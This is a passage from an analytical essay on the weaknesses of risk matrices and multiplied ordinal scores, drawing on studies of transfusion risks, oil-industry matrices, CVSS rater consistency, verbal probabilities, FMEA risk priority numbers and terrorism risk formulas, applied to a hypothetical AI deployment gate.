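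A negative correlation makes the failure possible, but whether it happens depends on where the line crosses the matrix's cut-offs. If z is 1.2, the middle of the line lies in the High cell and no hazards are rated Low. The matrix then correctly orders every pair of hazards with different levels, although the correlation is just as strong.

Vatanpour and colleagues think such correlations are common because risk managers work hardest to make serious risks rare. P, Q and S show the same pattern, with risk ratings of 3, 2 and 1 and consequence ratings of 3, 5 and 5. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues looked at twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian public health reports and judged severity themselves, on a scale from 10 to 100,000 in tenfold steps. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81.

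The matrix did fairly well. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a computed risk of 90, and no infection rated low had a risk above 3. The researchers found wrongly ordered levels only after adding four artificial hazards that followed the trend in the data. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope here.

### Tenfold grades

The blood data behaved better than Cox's line partly because the bands were tenfold. Such bands suit matrices, but they don't suit multiplication. Take this scale:

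| Grade | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | £10 |
| 2 | 0.1% | £100 |
| 3 | 1% | £1,000 |
| 4 | 10% | £10,000 |
| 5 | 100% | £100,000 |

A risk with likelihood 2 and consequence 3 scores 6 and has an expected loss of £1 (0.1% of £1,000). A risk with likelihood 1 and consequence 5 scores 5 but has an expected loss of £10 (0.01% of £100,000). The score ranks the smaller risk higher, which is called a rank reversal.

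Adding the grades gives 5 for the first and 6 for the second, which is the right order. Each grade here is a logarithm, meaning that it counts factors of ten. If L is the likelihood grade and C the consequence grade, then

expected loss = £10^(L + C − 5)

One extra point on either scale multiplies the expected loss by ten, so equal sums mean equal expected losses. Multiplying the grades multiplies two logarithms, and the result doesn't correspond to any loss. The International Maritime Organization's ship safety guidelines add the grades for this reason. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each cell of the maritime table contains a frequency index plus a severity index, and the total can be read as the logarithm of the risk.

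The reversal also occurs in the blood data. If the bands are numbered from 1 upwards, hepatitis B has frequency 2 and severity 3, for a product of 6, and HIV has frequency 1 and severity 5, for a product of 5. Hepatitis B therefore ranks higher, although its computed risk is 0.01 and HIV's is 0.1. The matrix itself doesn't reverse the two, because it puts both in the low category.

On this tenfold scale, the 25 cells make 300 pairs, and multiplication reverses the order of only four. All four compare a cell rated 2 and 3 with a cell rated 1 and 5, which scores lower despite its higher expected loss. Another 20 pairs have equal expected losses but different scores, and two pairs have different expected losses but the same score. The product of two well-matched tenfold ratings therefore orders risks better than its critics tend to suggest.

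Multiplying ratings works much less well when the scales are spaced differently. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) warns that a step on an evenly spaced scale then affects the score as much as a step on a logarithmic one. Suppose the five likelihood grades mean 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, while consequence rises tenfold per grade from £1,000 to £10 million. A 90% chance of losing £1 million scores 5 × 4 = 20, with an expected loss of £900,000. A 10% chance of losing £10 million scores only 1 × 5 = 5, but its expected loss is £1 million. On these scales, multiplication reverses the expected-loss order of 44 of the 300 pairs of matrix cells. Adding reverses 35, because the likelihood grades are no longer logarithms. The UK government's toolkit has a milder version of this mismatch, since its top and bottom grades are further apart for financial loss than for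 likelihood.

Weighting the factors of a product can't correct how it ranks risks. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix as multiplying likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6 before multiplying the two together. That would multiply every score by 0.24 and leave their order unchanged. But the scores in the matrix he prints are weighted sums, and changing the weights in a sum can change the order.

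Wall's deeper objection is that risk also depends on how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes. Expected loss treats a £100,000 loss as a hundred times as bad as a £1,000 loss, but not everyone does. In studies he cites, people's reactions to losses fit a power of the loss between about 0.5 and 0.8, so the larger loss feels ten to forty times as bad. The scores of 6 and 5 still rank the two risks in the wrong order at any power above 0.5, and at 0.5 the risks tie. For someone who minds large losses more than in proportion to their size, the gap between the two risks is wider than the tenfold gap in expected loss.

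### Thirty scores for 125 combinations

With three ratings there are more chances for error. If each step up in grade meant a tenfold increase on all three, multiplying the grades would rank 165 of the 7,750 pairs of combinations (about 2%) in the wrong order. P and S are one such pair. Their grades add up to 9 and 11, so S would be a hundred times worse than P, but P scores 27 and S scores 25. The calculation is hypothetical because nobody has shown what a tenfold increase in missing interpretability evidence would be.

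The product also loses information. The 125 combinations of three ratings have only 30 distinct products:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24, 25, 27, 30, 32, 36, 40, 45, 48, 50, 60, 64, 75, 80, 100, 125

Nine of the possible scores are 10 or below, and none falls between 100 and 125. Half of all combinations score 20 or less, and 114 score 60 or less, so a manager who takes 60 as the middle of the scale will be badly misled. The most common scores are 12 and 20, with nine combinations each. A score of 20 could describe an opaque system with risk 1, evidence shortfall 5 and consequence 4, or a better understood one with ratings of 2, 2 and 5.

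Sharing a score isn't always a fault, because a gate needs only two or three outcomes and 30 scores are plenty for that. The more serious loss happens earlier, when very different amounts get the same grade, which Cox calls range compression. In the blood data, risks in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand. Wolters Kluwer points to an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization that puts an accident with one or two deaths in the same category as mass casualties and the loss of a whole aircraft.

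Krisper adds two problems caused by multiplication itself. First, if a scale starts at 0, a single 0 makes the whole score 0. For example, if 0 meant "fully explained" on a scale of evidence shortfall, a fully explained model would score 0 however dangerous it was. Second, a tiny change in the evidence can move a rating up a grade, and this affects the score most at the low end of the scale. Moving from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while moving from 4 to 5 raises it by a quarter. Assessors therefore need to be most exact about the lowest ratings.

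### Thirty oil-industry papers

The largest check of published matrices comes from the oil and gas industry. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched an online library of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They dropped 120 published before 2000, then kept the 68 that recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

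All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a risk in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than risks in red cells. In one illustration, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red, with an expected loss of $11.25 million. The sample shows that people who presented their matrices as examples to follow had not checked them, but it can't show how common such flaws are among all users, because the researchers selected papers that promoted matrices.

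They then recomputed one published example, about fluid leaking away while a well is being drilled. The original matrix has six grades on each scale. In most of the 30 papers a higher grade is worse. Five use the opposite convention, as this example did before the researchers reversed it, but both conventions record the same judgments.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
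|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million |
| Well control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million |

The company would deal with fluid losses first and a blowout last if it used ascending grades, but would deal with the blowout first if it used descending grades. The expected losses in the last column use $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues adopt elsewhere in their paper. The ascending scores rank the three outcomes in exactly the reverse order of expected loss, although the first two have nearly equal expected losses.

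A little algebra explains the switch. If an outcome has ascending grades a and b, its descending score is

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab

The grades for the well control problem and the blowout both add up to 8, so the two risks differ only in the last term, which is larger for the more even pair, 3 and 5. A larger product means a worse risk under ascending grades but a milder one under descending grades. Multiplying ascending grades therefore gives priority to middling risks, while multiplying descending grades gives priority to extreme ones.

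The same thing happens to the deployment score if the five grades are reversed, so that low scores are the bad ones. P becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, Q becomes 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 and S becomes 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. S was rated the safest of the three and is now rated the most dangerous. A gate that blocks scores of 12 or less would stop Q and S and let P through.

The ranking also depended on the width of the bands. Thomas and colleagues made each probability band n times as wide as the one below, with the lowest ending at 1%, and varied n. Under ascending grades with n at 2.15, the well control problem ranks first with 25, and fluid losses and the blowout tie at 24. At 2.2, the well control problem drops to last with 20, because one cut-off moves from 9.9% to 10.6% and its 10% probability falls into a lower band. The other two still tie at 24. At 2.25, the scores are 24 for fluid losses, 20 for well control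 and 18 for the blowout. The order stayed the same in one of the four tests, in which they varied the consequence bands under ascending grades.

The study examines how matrices rank risks but doesn't follow what oil companies did with the rankings. Thomas and colleagues say they know of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, though they concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing.

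### Coarse screening

That concession is close to what many defenders claim. Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, argues that matrices start useful discussions, make priorities more consistent and direct attention to the biggest risks. He accepts most of the critics' findings within their scope, but thinks we learn little about real use by studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the oil study in 2013, practitioners answered that matrices are good communication tools despite their flaws, and he replied that they lead people into the wrong conversation.

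The strongest defence of the risk matrix limits it to coarse screening with well-defined categories. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says that levels defined only as "high", "medium" or "low" have little value beyond rough screening and perhaps ranking risks within one project, so companies usually define them more quantitatively. The Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project. It notes that when the likelihood and consequence bands each span a factor of ten, risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell, and it warns against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

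Cox's first two conditions support this defence when both scales have tenfold bands with definite limits. A cell whose grades sum to s covers expected losses from 10^(s − 2) to 10^s times the smallest expected loss on the matrix. If cells with a sum of 4 or less are green and cells with a sum of 7 or more are red, every red risk is at least ten times as large as every green one. The two diagonals of yellow cells between them also satisfy betweenness. A matrix that multiplies the grades can meet both conditions too, if green cells have products of 3 or less and red cells have products of 10 or more.

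This guarantee holds for any correlation between likelihood and loss. But if likelihood falls tenfold whenever loss rises tenfold, all the risks lie close to one diagonal and the screen can't separate them.

It also requires closed bands, but many real scales are open at the ends. In the UK toolkit, the cell for the lowest likelihood and the highest impact contains both a one in a billion chance of losing £2 million (an expected loss of a fifth of a penny) and a 4% chance of losing £1 billion (an expected loss of £40 million). The only safe colour for that cell is yellow, meaning that someone should look more closely, which is a perfectly good result for coarse screening.

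A gate that only permits or blocks has no intermediate category like the yellow cells in a risk matrix. Suppose the evidence shortfall is 3 and the risk rating is 2. A consequence of 4 scores 24 and passes, while a consequence of 5 scores 30 and is blocked. If each risk and consequence rating covers a tenfold range, a permitted system at the top of both its ranges can have almost ten times the expected loss of a blocked system at the bottom of both its ranges. By Cox's result about shared edges, no two-outcome rule based on such grades can avoid errors like this, even if experts fill in the decision table by hand. Sending the middle cases to a fuller analysis would remove the worst errors, and gates that refer such cases to a human reviewer already do something similar.

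Anchoring can't help with the evidence shortfall rating, because missing evidence has no unit. Krisper's complaint about lost uncertainty suggests recording the missing evidence as uncertainty in the risk rating instead. A single grade can't show how sure the assessors are, and the Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix rather than a single point. If nobody has studied a model's internals, its risk rating should have a longer bar. S's risk rating might then range from 1 to 3, and its score would range from 25 to 75, on both sides of the gate.

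Better evidence about which methods work will come slowly. Krisper notes that years can pass between an assessment and the event it was about, and by then the assessors may have left. He admits that this also affects quantitative methods, including the one his group is developing to replace the matrix.

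## Experiments with people who assign and read ratings

The calculations so far assume that assessors pick the right grades and that readers understand the result. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly outside AI, and neither holds up very well.

### Reading a nonlinear matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments modelled on the risk matrix in the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of emergencies that could hit the country. The matrix has five grades of likelihood, each covering chances about five times as high as the grade before. For example, grade 2 means 0.2% to 1% and grade 3 means 1% to 5%.

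The first experiment had 1,426 participants, matched to the UK population by age and sex. Each saw imaginary flood risks in one of four formats: an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high grades, or a short text. They answered eight easy questions, such as what grade a risk had, and 18 harder ones that compared risks. Some of the harder questions described two floods that planners had made less likely and asked which one's likelihood had fallen more. It's easy to get these wrong because a fall from grade 4 to 3 and a fall from grade 2 to 1 are both one grade, but the first could take a probability from 15% to 3% and the second only from 0.5% to 0.1%.

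People using the ordinary matrix averaged 6.8 correct answers on the eight easy questions, but only 7.6 on the 18 hard ones. The questions were multiple choice, and random guessing would have scored 5 on the hard ones. The text group averaged 7.2 on these, which was not significantly worse than the ordinary matrix. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, with an average of 7.75.

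In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, Sutherland and colleagues also varied the labels. About half the participants saw grades labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the rest saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Everyone was told that each step meant a fivefold increase. There were 12 conditions, combining the two sets of labels with three formats and two ways of showing the key. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the fivefold ones, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations (f = 0.41, the largest effect in either experiment). Some of this gain is trivial, because the fivefold labels make the answer to "How many times more likely is risk A than risk B?" almost obvious. Without those questions, f was still 0.34. Moving the key onto the axes had no overall effect.

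So people who had just read that the scale was fivefold often failed to use that fact unless the labels reminded them. Most participants had never used a risk matrix, but those who had also did better with the new labels, scoring 9.9 against 7.9. Scientific training doesn't solve the problem either. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes but only 56% did so with logarithmic axes.

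The fivefold labels would also make it valid to multiply likelihood by consequence, provided that each step on both scales really is fivefold. Multiplying powers of five adds their exponents, which is the correct way to combine logarithmic grades. But the experimenters told participants that each impact grade was five times as bad as the last, whereas the register's impact scale is only ordinal. Nobody could honestly label the worst grade of evidence shortfall 625 either. Sutherland and colleagues concede that such numbers could make an imprecise assessment look more precise than it is.

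Participants also had to choose between lowering a flood's likelihood by one grade and lowering its impact by one grade, at the same cost. On the scales they were given, both options cut the expected loss to a fifth. They chose to lower the impact in about 55% of cases, whatever format they saw. Multiplying likelihood by consequence does not account for this preference for avoiding severe outcomes.

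Colour may also affect how people use a matrix. According to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet about this research, people were biased towards changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people showed the bias most. This evidence is preliminary. A deployment threshold could have a similar effect. A team might choose to lower one system's score from 30 to 27 rather than another's from 100 to 50, because only the first change would get a system released.

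### Scoring the same vulnerability

The best evidence on how people assign ratings comes from computer security. Many organisations grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor picks a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the values into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into one of five severity bands, from None to Critical.

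Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 current CVSS users to score four flaws each. The participants had used the system for 6.5 years on average. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said that the attack came over the network and 30% that it was local. The Scope metric records whether a flaw can affect resources beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for all five flaws for which the researchers analysed it.

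The researchers deliberately picked metrics that experienced assessors found troublesome, so disagreement on ordinary cases is probably lower, but it's unlikely to be negligible. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which participants scored three fixed flaws and seven chosen at random. In that survey, 38% of the evaluations differed in severity from those in the main US vulnerability database.

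People also disagreed with themselves. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two new ones, and 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient. An organisation that sees two assessors disagree may therefore be wrong to look for a difference in their expertise or values, since one assessor rating the same flaw twice could have given the same two answers.

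Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy in this study, although Allodi and colleagues had earlier found that experience helped. Participants were more accurate if they consulted the official documentation while scoring or could answer questions about difficult cases in it. About 30% of participants had never read it.

One participant admitted to choosing a physical attack vector arbitrarily to force a Low score, because honest answers gave a score that seemed too high. This would be even easier with the deployment score, because assessors who know that the gate is at 30 can decide that they want a system released, then choose three grades whose product is below 30.

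Raters can agree much more closely under better conditions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people applied a scoring rubric for AI vulnerabilities to a set of 25 threats. They first practised on two examples, and the questionnaire specified the system architecture for each threat. Their inputs led to the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that Oracle is also consistent, with little disagreement among the many comparable scores it has published. An AI developer could reasonably hope to match this consistency for risk and consequence if it defined its grades carefully and trained its assessors, but grades of interpretability evidence may be harder to agree on.

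Agreement between ratings can seem high or low depending on the statistic used. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored 57 medical interactions twice and gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but the weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16. This can happen when nearly every case gets the same grade. For example, two raters who each randomly label 92% of cases "medium" and the rest "high" will agree about 85% of the time.

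Some statistics also assume that the grades are evenly spaced. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which gave a poor result of 0.33 for the 70–30 split on the Chrome flaw. On another flaw, about 60% of participants chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent", and the coefficient was 0.75. It was higher, though the participants weren't obviously more united, because "adjacent" is next to "network" on the list and the coefficient counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as smaller.

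### What "likely" means

Likelihood grades often have verbal labels, and people translate the same words into very different numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies that asked people to do this. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but interpretations varied widely both between and within studies.

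Professionals also differ in what they mean by "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because even a 10% chance is high for an avalanche. An engineer whose systems normally fail once in ten thousand uses might likewise call a 5% chance of failure "likely", while a colleague used to experimental prototypes might call it "unlikely".

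Official definitions don't fully agree either. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines "likely" as 66–90%, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as 66–100% and NATO as 60–90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

Printing a range of percentages beside each grade, as the UK government's toolkit does, makes people's interpretations less consistent than one might expect. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes studies of the climate panel's scale in which giving people the conversion table only slightly reduced inconsistency in how they interpreted the terms. Some people reversed the order of the terms. If assessors can't agree on which of two labels is higher, their pooled ratings don't even form an ordinal scale.

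People also tend to interpret extreme probability phrases as closer to the middle of the scale. In *Verbal probabilities*, participants gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the US intelligence guidelines do, and "almost certainly" a lower one. They matched the guidelines almost perfectly on "roughly even chance". This matters for a multiplied score because it is most sensitive to errors at the bottom of a scale.

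It's less clear how consistent each person is. Several literature reviews cited by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person interprets a word in much the same way each time, even though people differ from one another. Other studies dispute this, because interpretations depend heavily on context. If each assessor is consistent, an organisation could find out what they mean by "likely" and correct for it, but it can't correct for random changes like those Wunder and colleagues observed.

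### From one grade to an eightfold difference

Multiplying grades magnifies small disagreements between assessors. Suppose three assessors grade system P, which originally had a 3 on every scale. One is a grade more lenient throughout, and another is a grade stricter.

| Assessor | Risk | Evidence shortfall | Consequence | Score | Gate at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Passes |
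| Middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Passes |
| Strict | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | Blocked |

The lenient and strict assessors are each only one grade from the middle, but the strict assessor's score is eight times the lenient assessor's. Whether P passes also depends on what the organisation averages. The mean of the three scores is 33, which blocks P, but averaging the grades first and then multiplying gives 27, which lets P pass.

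This is an extreme case, since each assessor leans the same way on all three scales. In a more typical case, from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded the strength of AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 60% of 30 cases and were within one grade of each other in 96.7%. These rates are close to what you'd get if each assessor independently chose the middle of three adjacent grades three times in four, and otherwise chose the grade above or below it with equal probability.

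If assessors graded P with errors like these, independently on each scale, about one in four would give it a score of at least 30 and block it. Two assessors would reach opposite decisions 38% of the time. The results in the table's lenient and strict rows would be very rare, but a single extra grade raises P's score from 27 to 36.

The decision on S, with grades of 1, 5 and 5, is more fragile in a different way, because it depends on whether the chance of failure is in the lowest band or the one above it. The gate can't block S while its risk rating is 1. If an assessor raises that rating to 2, the gate will block S even if the assessor also lowers both of the other grades to 4, because 2 × 4 × 4 is 32.

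### Agreement and accuracy

None of these experiments involved a committee deciding whether to release an AI system. Most participants in the flood experiments were members of the public who had no experience of risk matrices and looked at one or two risks at a time. The CVSS users worked alone from short descriptions, whereas assessors usually know more about a flaw and can ask colleagues. In the same survey, 55% said coworkers always or often reviewed their scores. A committee that discusses its grades might cancel out much of the random error, or its members might follow whoever speaks first.

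Research with professionals is closer to the real setting, but it is hard to tell from it which answer is right. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, had healthcare professionals assess identical scenarios with an ordinary risk matrix and with a method that shows uncertainty as a range on each axis. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability. The choice of method therefore affects the rating, but the study doesn't show which method is closer to the true risk.

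The studies of vulnerability scoring have a similar limitation. The 92.5% match in *Beyond the Mandate* is with bands derived from one person's ratings, which could be wrong. Some studies use the US database as the standard, but participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues complained that it doesn't strictly follow the CVSS guidelines.

Even perfect agreement among raters using one scoring system wouldn't show that it's the right system to use. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with other systems for ranking vulnerabilities and finds kappas between −0.01 and 0.01, which means no agreement beyond chance. These systems partly measure different things, such as how severe a flaw is and how likely attackers are to exploit it, so the result doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But two teams using different systems could each be perfectly consistent and still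 fix different flaws first.

Assessors can also agree because they saw the same evidence. Three people might all give S a risk rating of 1 after reading the same test report. If the tests missed a serious failure, all three would be wrong, but their score in a study of agreement would still be perfect.

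## Fields that multiplied three factors

Engineers and governments multiplied three factors long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Car makers multiplied three ratings to decide which possible faults to deal with first, and the US government has multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence to help allocate money for protection against terrorism. The car industry stopped multiplying its ratings in 2019, while the government kept its formula but revised it several times.

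### The risk priority number

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for faults before a product reaches customers. A team lists the ways a part, or a step in making it, could fail, then rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the cause is likely to arise) and detection (how poorly the planned checks would catch it, so 10 is the worst). Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Teams prioritize the failures with the highest RPNs.

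Detection in this formula corresponds to the evidence shortfall in the deployment score. Both ratings measure what people cannot see, and a higher rating is worse. A crack that no inspection would find scores higher than an equally likely and equally dangerous crack that every bench test would find.

The car makers had a better reason to multiply, though. Suppose one bracket in 100 is cracked and inspection misses one crack in ten. Then one bracket in 1,000 reaches a customer cracked, and multiplying that rate by the cost of each such crack gives the expected loss per bracket. Unlike an evidence shortfall, detection therefore stands for a probability, the chance that a fault escapes inspection. If multiplying grades worked badly even in FMEA, it's hard to see why it would work better for AI.

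In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, Bowles (2003) called the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The ratings are ordinal, so relabelling them can reorder failures just as it reorders P, Q and S. The 1,000 combinations of ratings also give only 120 different products, so 880 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur, including all those between 900 and 1,000. The values 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 different combinations.

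A shared score can do harm when the failures behind it differ in seriousness. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, describes two failures that both score 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3. Checks catch nearly all the bad parts, but one that gets through can kill a customer. The second has ratings of 3, 8 and 10, in the same order, so most of the bad parts get through, but the worst they can do is annoy somebody.

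Car makers knew about this problem and required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. An organisation that multiplies ratings for AI and blocks everything above a threshold would be copying the car industry's method without this rule. If it also required a review of any system with a consequence rating of 5, S, which scores 25, could no longer go straight into use.

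### The table that replaced it

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and the VDA, the German car makers' association, published a joint FMEA handbook in 2019. It kept the three ratings from 1 to 10 and redefined the grades, but replaced the product with a table that gives every combination of ratings an action priority of High, Medium or Low. A team must respond to a High priority and should respond to a Medium one, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*.

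In slides about the handbook, AIAG and VDA (2019) criticized the RPN for weighting each factor equally and for not distinguishing between combinations that share a value. They gave the example of 21 combinations that all produce an RPN of 80. The new table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

These two reasons are practical and don't depend on measurement theory, but critics had already raised a theoretical objection. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) proposed a way to rank failures from qualitative grades without an "arbitrary" conversion into numbers. A table also meets this objection, because it would work equally well if the grades were letters.

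Here is how the RPN and the table treat six failures. The first pair is from Quality Digest and the second is from Barsalou (2022), who also uses it to show that two very different failures can have the same RPN.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 | High |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | Medium |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
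| 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 | High |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The table ranks the more dangerous failure higher in each of the first two pairs. But the failure in the last row gets a Low despite having the worst possible severity, while a failure with a severity of 3 gets a Medium. These ratings reflect someone's judgment about how much occurrence should count against severity.

The last two rows are the closest comparison for S, which has the worst grades for evidence shortfall and consequence and a 1 for risk. Under the car industry's table, such a case would also pass, and it would also require action if its lowest rating rose from 1 to 2. If a team wrongly gives a failure a 1 for occurrence, the table is wrong in the same way as the product.

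SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced action priorities. Barsalou's example shows that the two methods sort failures differently, and most people would prefer the table's order. The example doesn't show whether the change prevented any accidents or recalls. To find out, researchers would need manufacturers' records from before and after the switch, and would have to separate the effect of the table from that of the new grade definitions, which were introduced at the same time.

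### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a US method for protecting infrastructure that calculates terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If a dam has a 1% chance of being attacked in a year, an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding and a successful attack would cost $500 million, the risk is $1 million a year.

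These factors are probabilities and amounts of money, so the objections to multiplying grades don't apply. The formula can still give the wrong answer. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that it doesn't adjust for correlations among the factors.

In a hypothetical example, a stadium is full on half of all days and empty on the rest. The consequence of an attack is 1 on a full day and 0 on an empty one. Attackers are ready to strike on half of all days, so the threat is 1 on those days and 0 on the others, and every attack succeeds. Average threat and average consequence are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25. This equals the true average of threat times consequence if attackers choose their days at random. The true average is 0.5 if they are ready only when the stadium is full, and 0 if they are ready only when it is empty.

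In general,

average of (T × C) = (average T × average C) + covariance of T and C

where the covariance is positive if threat and consequence tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying the averages leaves it out. For the stadium it is 0.25 or −0.25 in the two extreme cases, which is as large as the part that the formula keeps.

Multiplying averages can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second stadium is full on 40% of days, and attackers are ready to strike it on exactly those days. The product of the averages is 0.16, but the true figure is 0.4. If attackers are ready to strike the first stadium only when it is empty, it has no risk, yet a defender who trusts the formula will protect it before the second.

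The defender can still multiply correlated factors by using the average consequence on days when attackers are ready, instead of the average over all days. For the second stadium, the average on those days is 1, and 0.4 × 1 gives the right answer. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts that conditional probabilities of this kind can, in principle, be multiplied.

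Formulas that multiply three factors can't easily represent feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes another. For example, guarding one of two stadiums may send the attackers to the other. The first stadium's score would then fall although the city was no safer. For the same reason, the scores of separate targets don't add up to a total risk when the attackers can hit only one of them. Cox preferred models in which the defender works out how the attacker would respond to each defence and picks the one with the best result.

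### The dispute over intelligent attackers

The National Research Council's committee viewed the formula much more favorably when it was applied to natural disasters. Engineers used an early form of it to forecast floods on the Thames in the 19th century. In a modern flood study, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the resulting damage. Analysts can estimate these from river records and physical models, and check their predictions against real floods. The committee judged the government's models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art, though estimates in mature fields like this can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more.

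For terrorism, it concluded that the three factors are a sensible way to break down the problem, but that their product is "not an adequate calculation tool". The factors usually depend on one another, and attackers react to defences.

Risk analyst Barry Ezell and four colleagues disagreed. They argued in 2010 that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of a natural event or an engineering failure. In each case, an expert estimates the probability from what is currently known.

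Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with an example in which the attacker can learn more than the defender. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should defend only against B.

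But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The two defences compare as follows:

- Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

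The defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew, but they still led to the worse choice. If the attacker's research could shift the chances only slightly, defending B alone would be right again. So the defender needs to know what the attacker might find out, which the formula doesn't include.

Brown and Cox also show that a ranking of likely attacks can become wrong once an attacker sees it. If experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker always picks the third on the list, the two ranked most likely will never happen.

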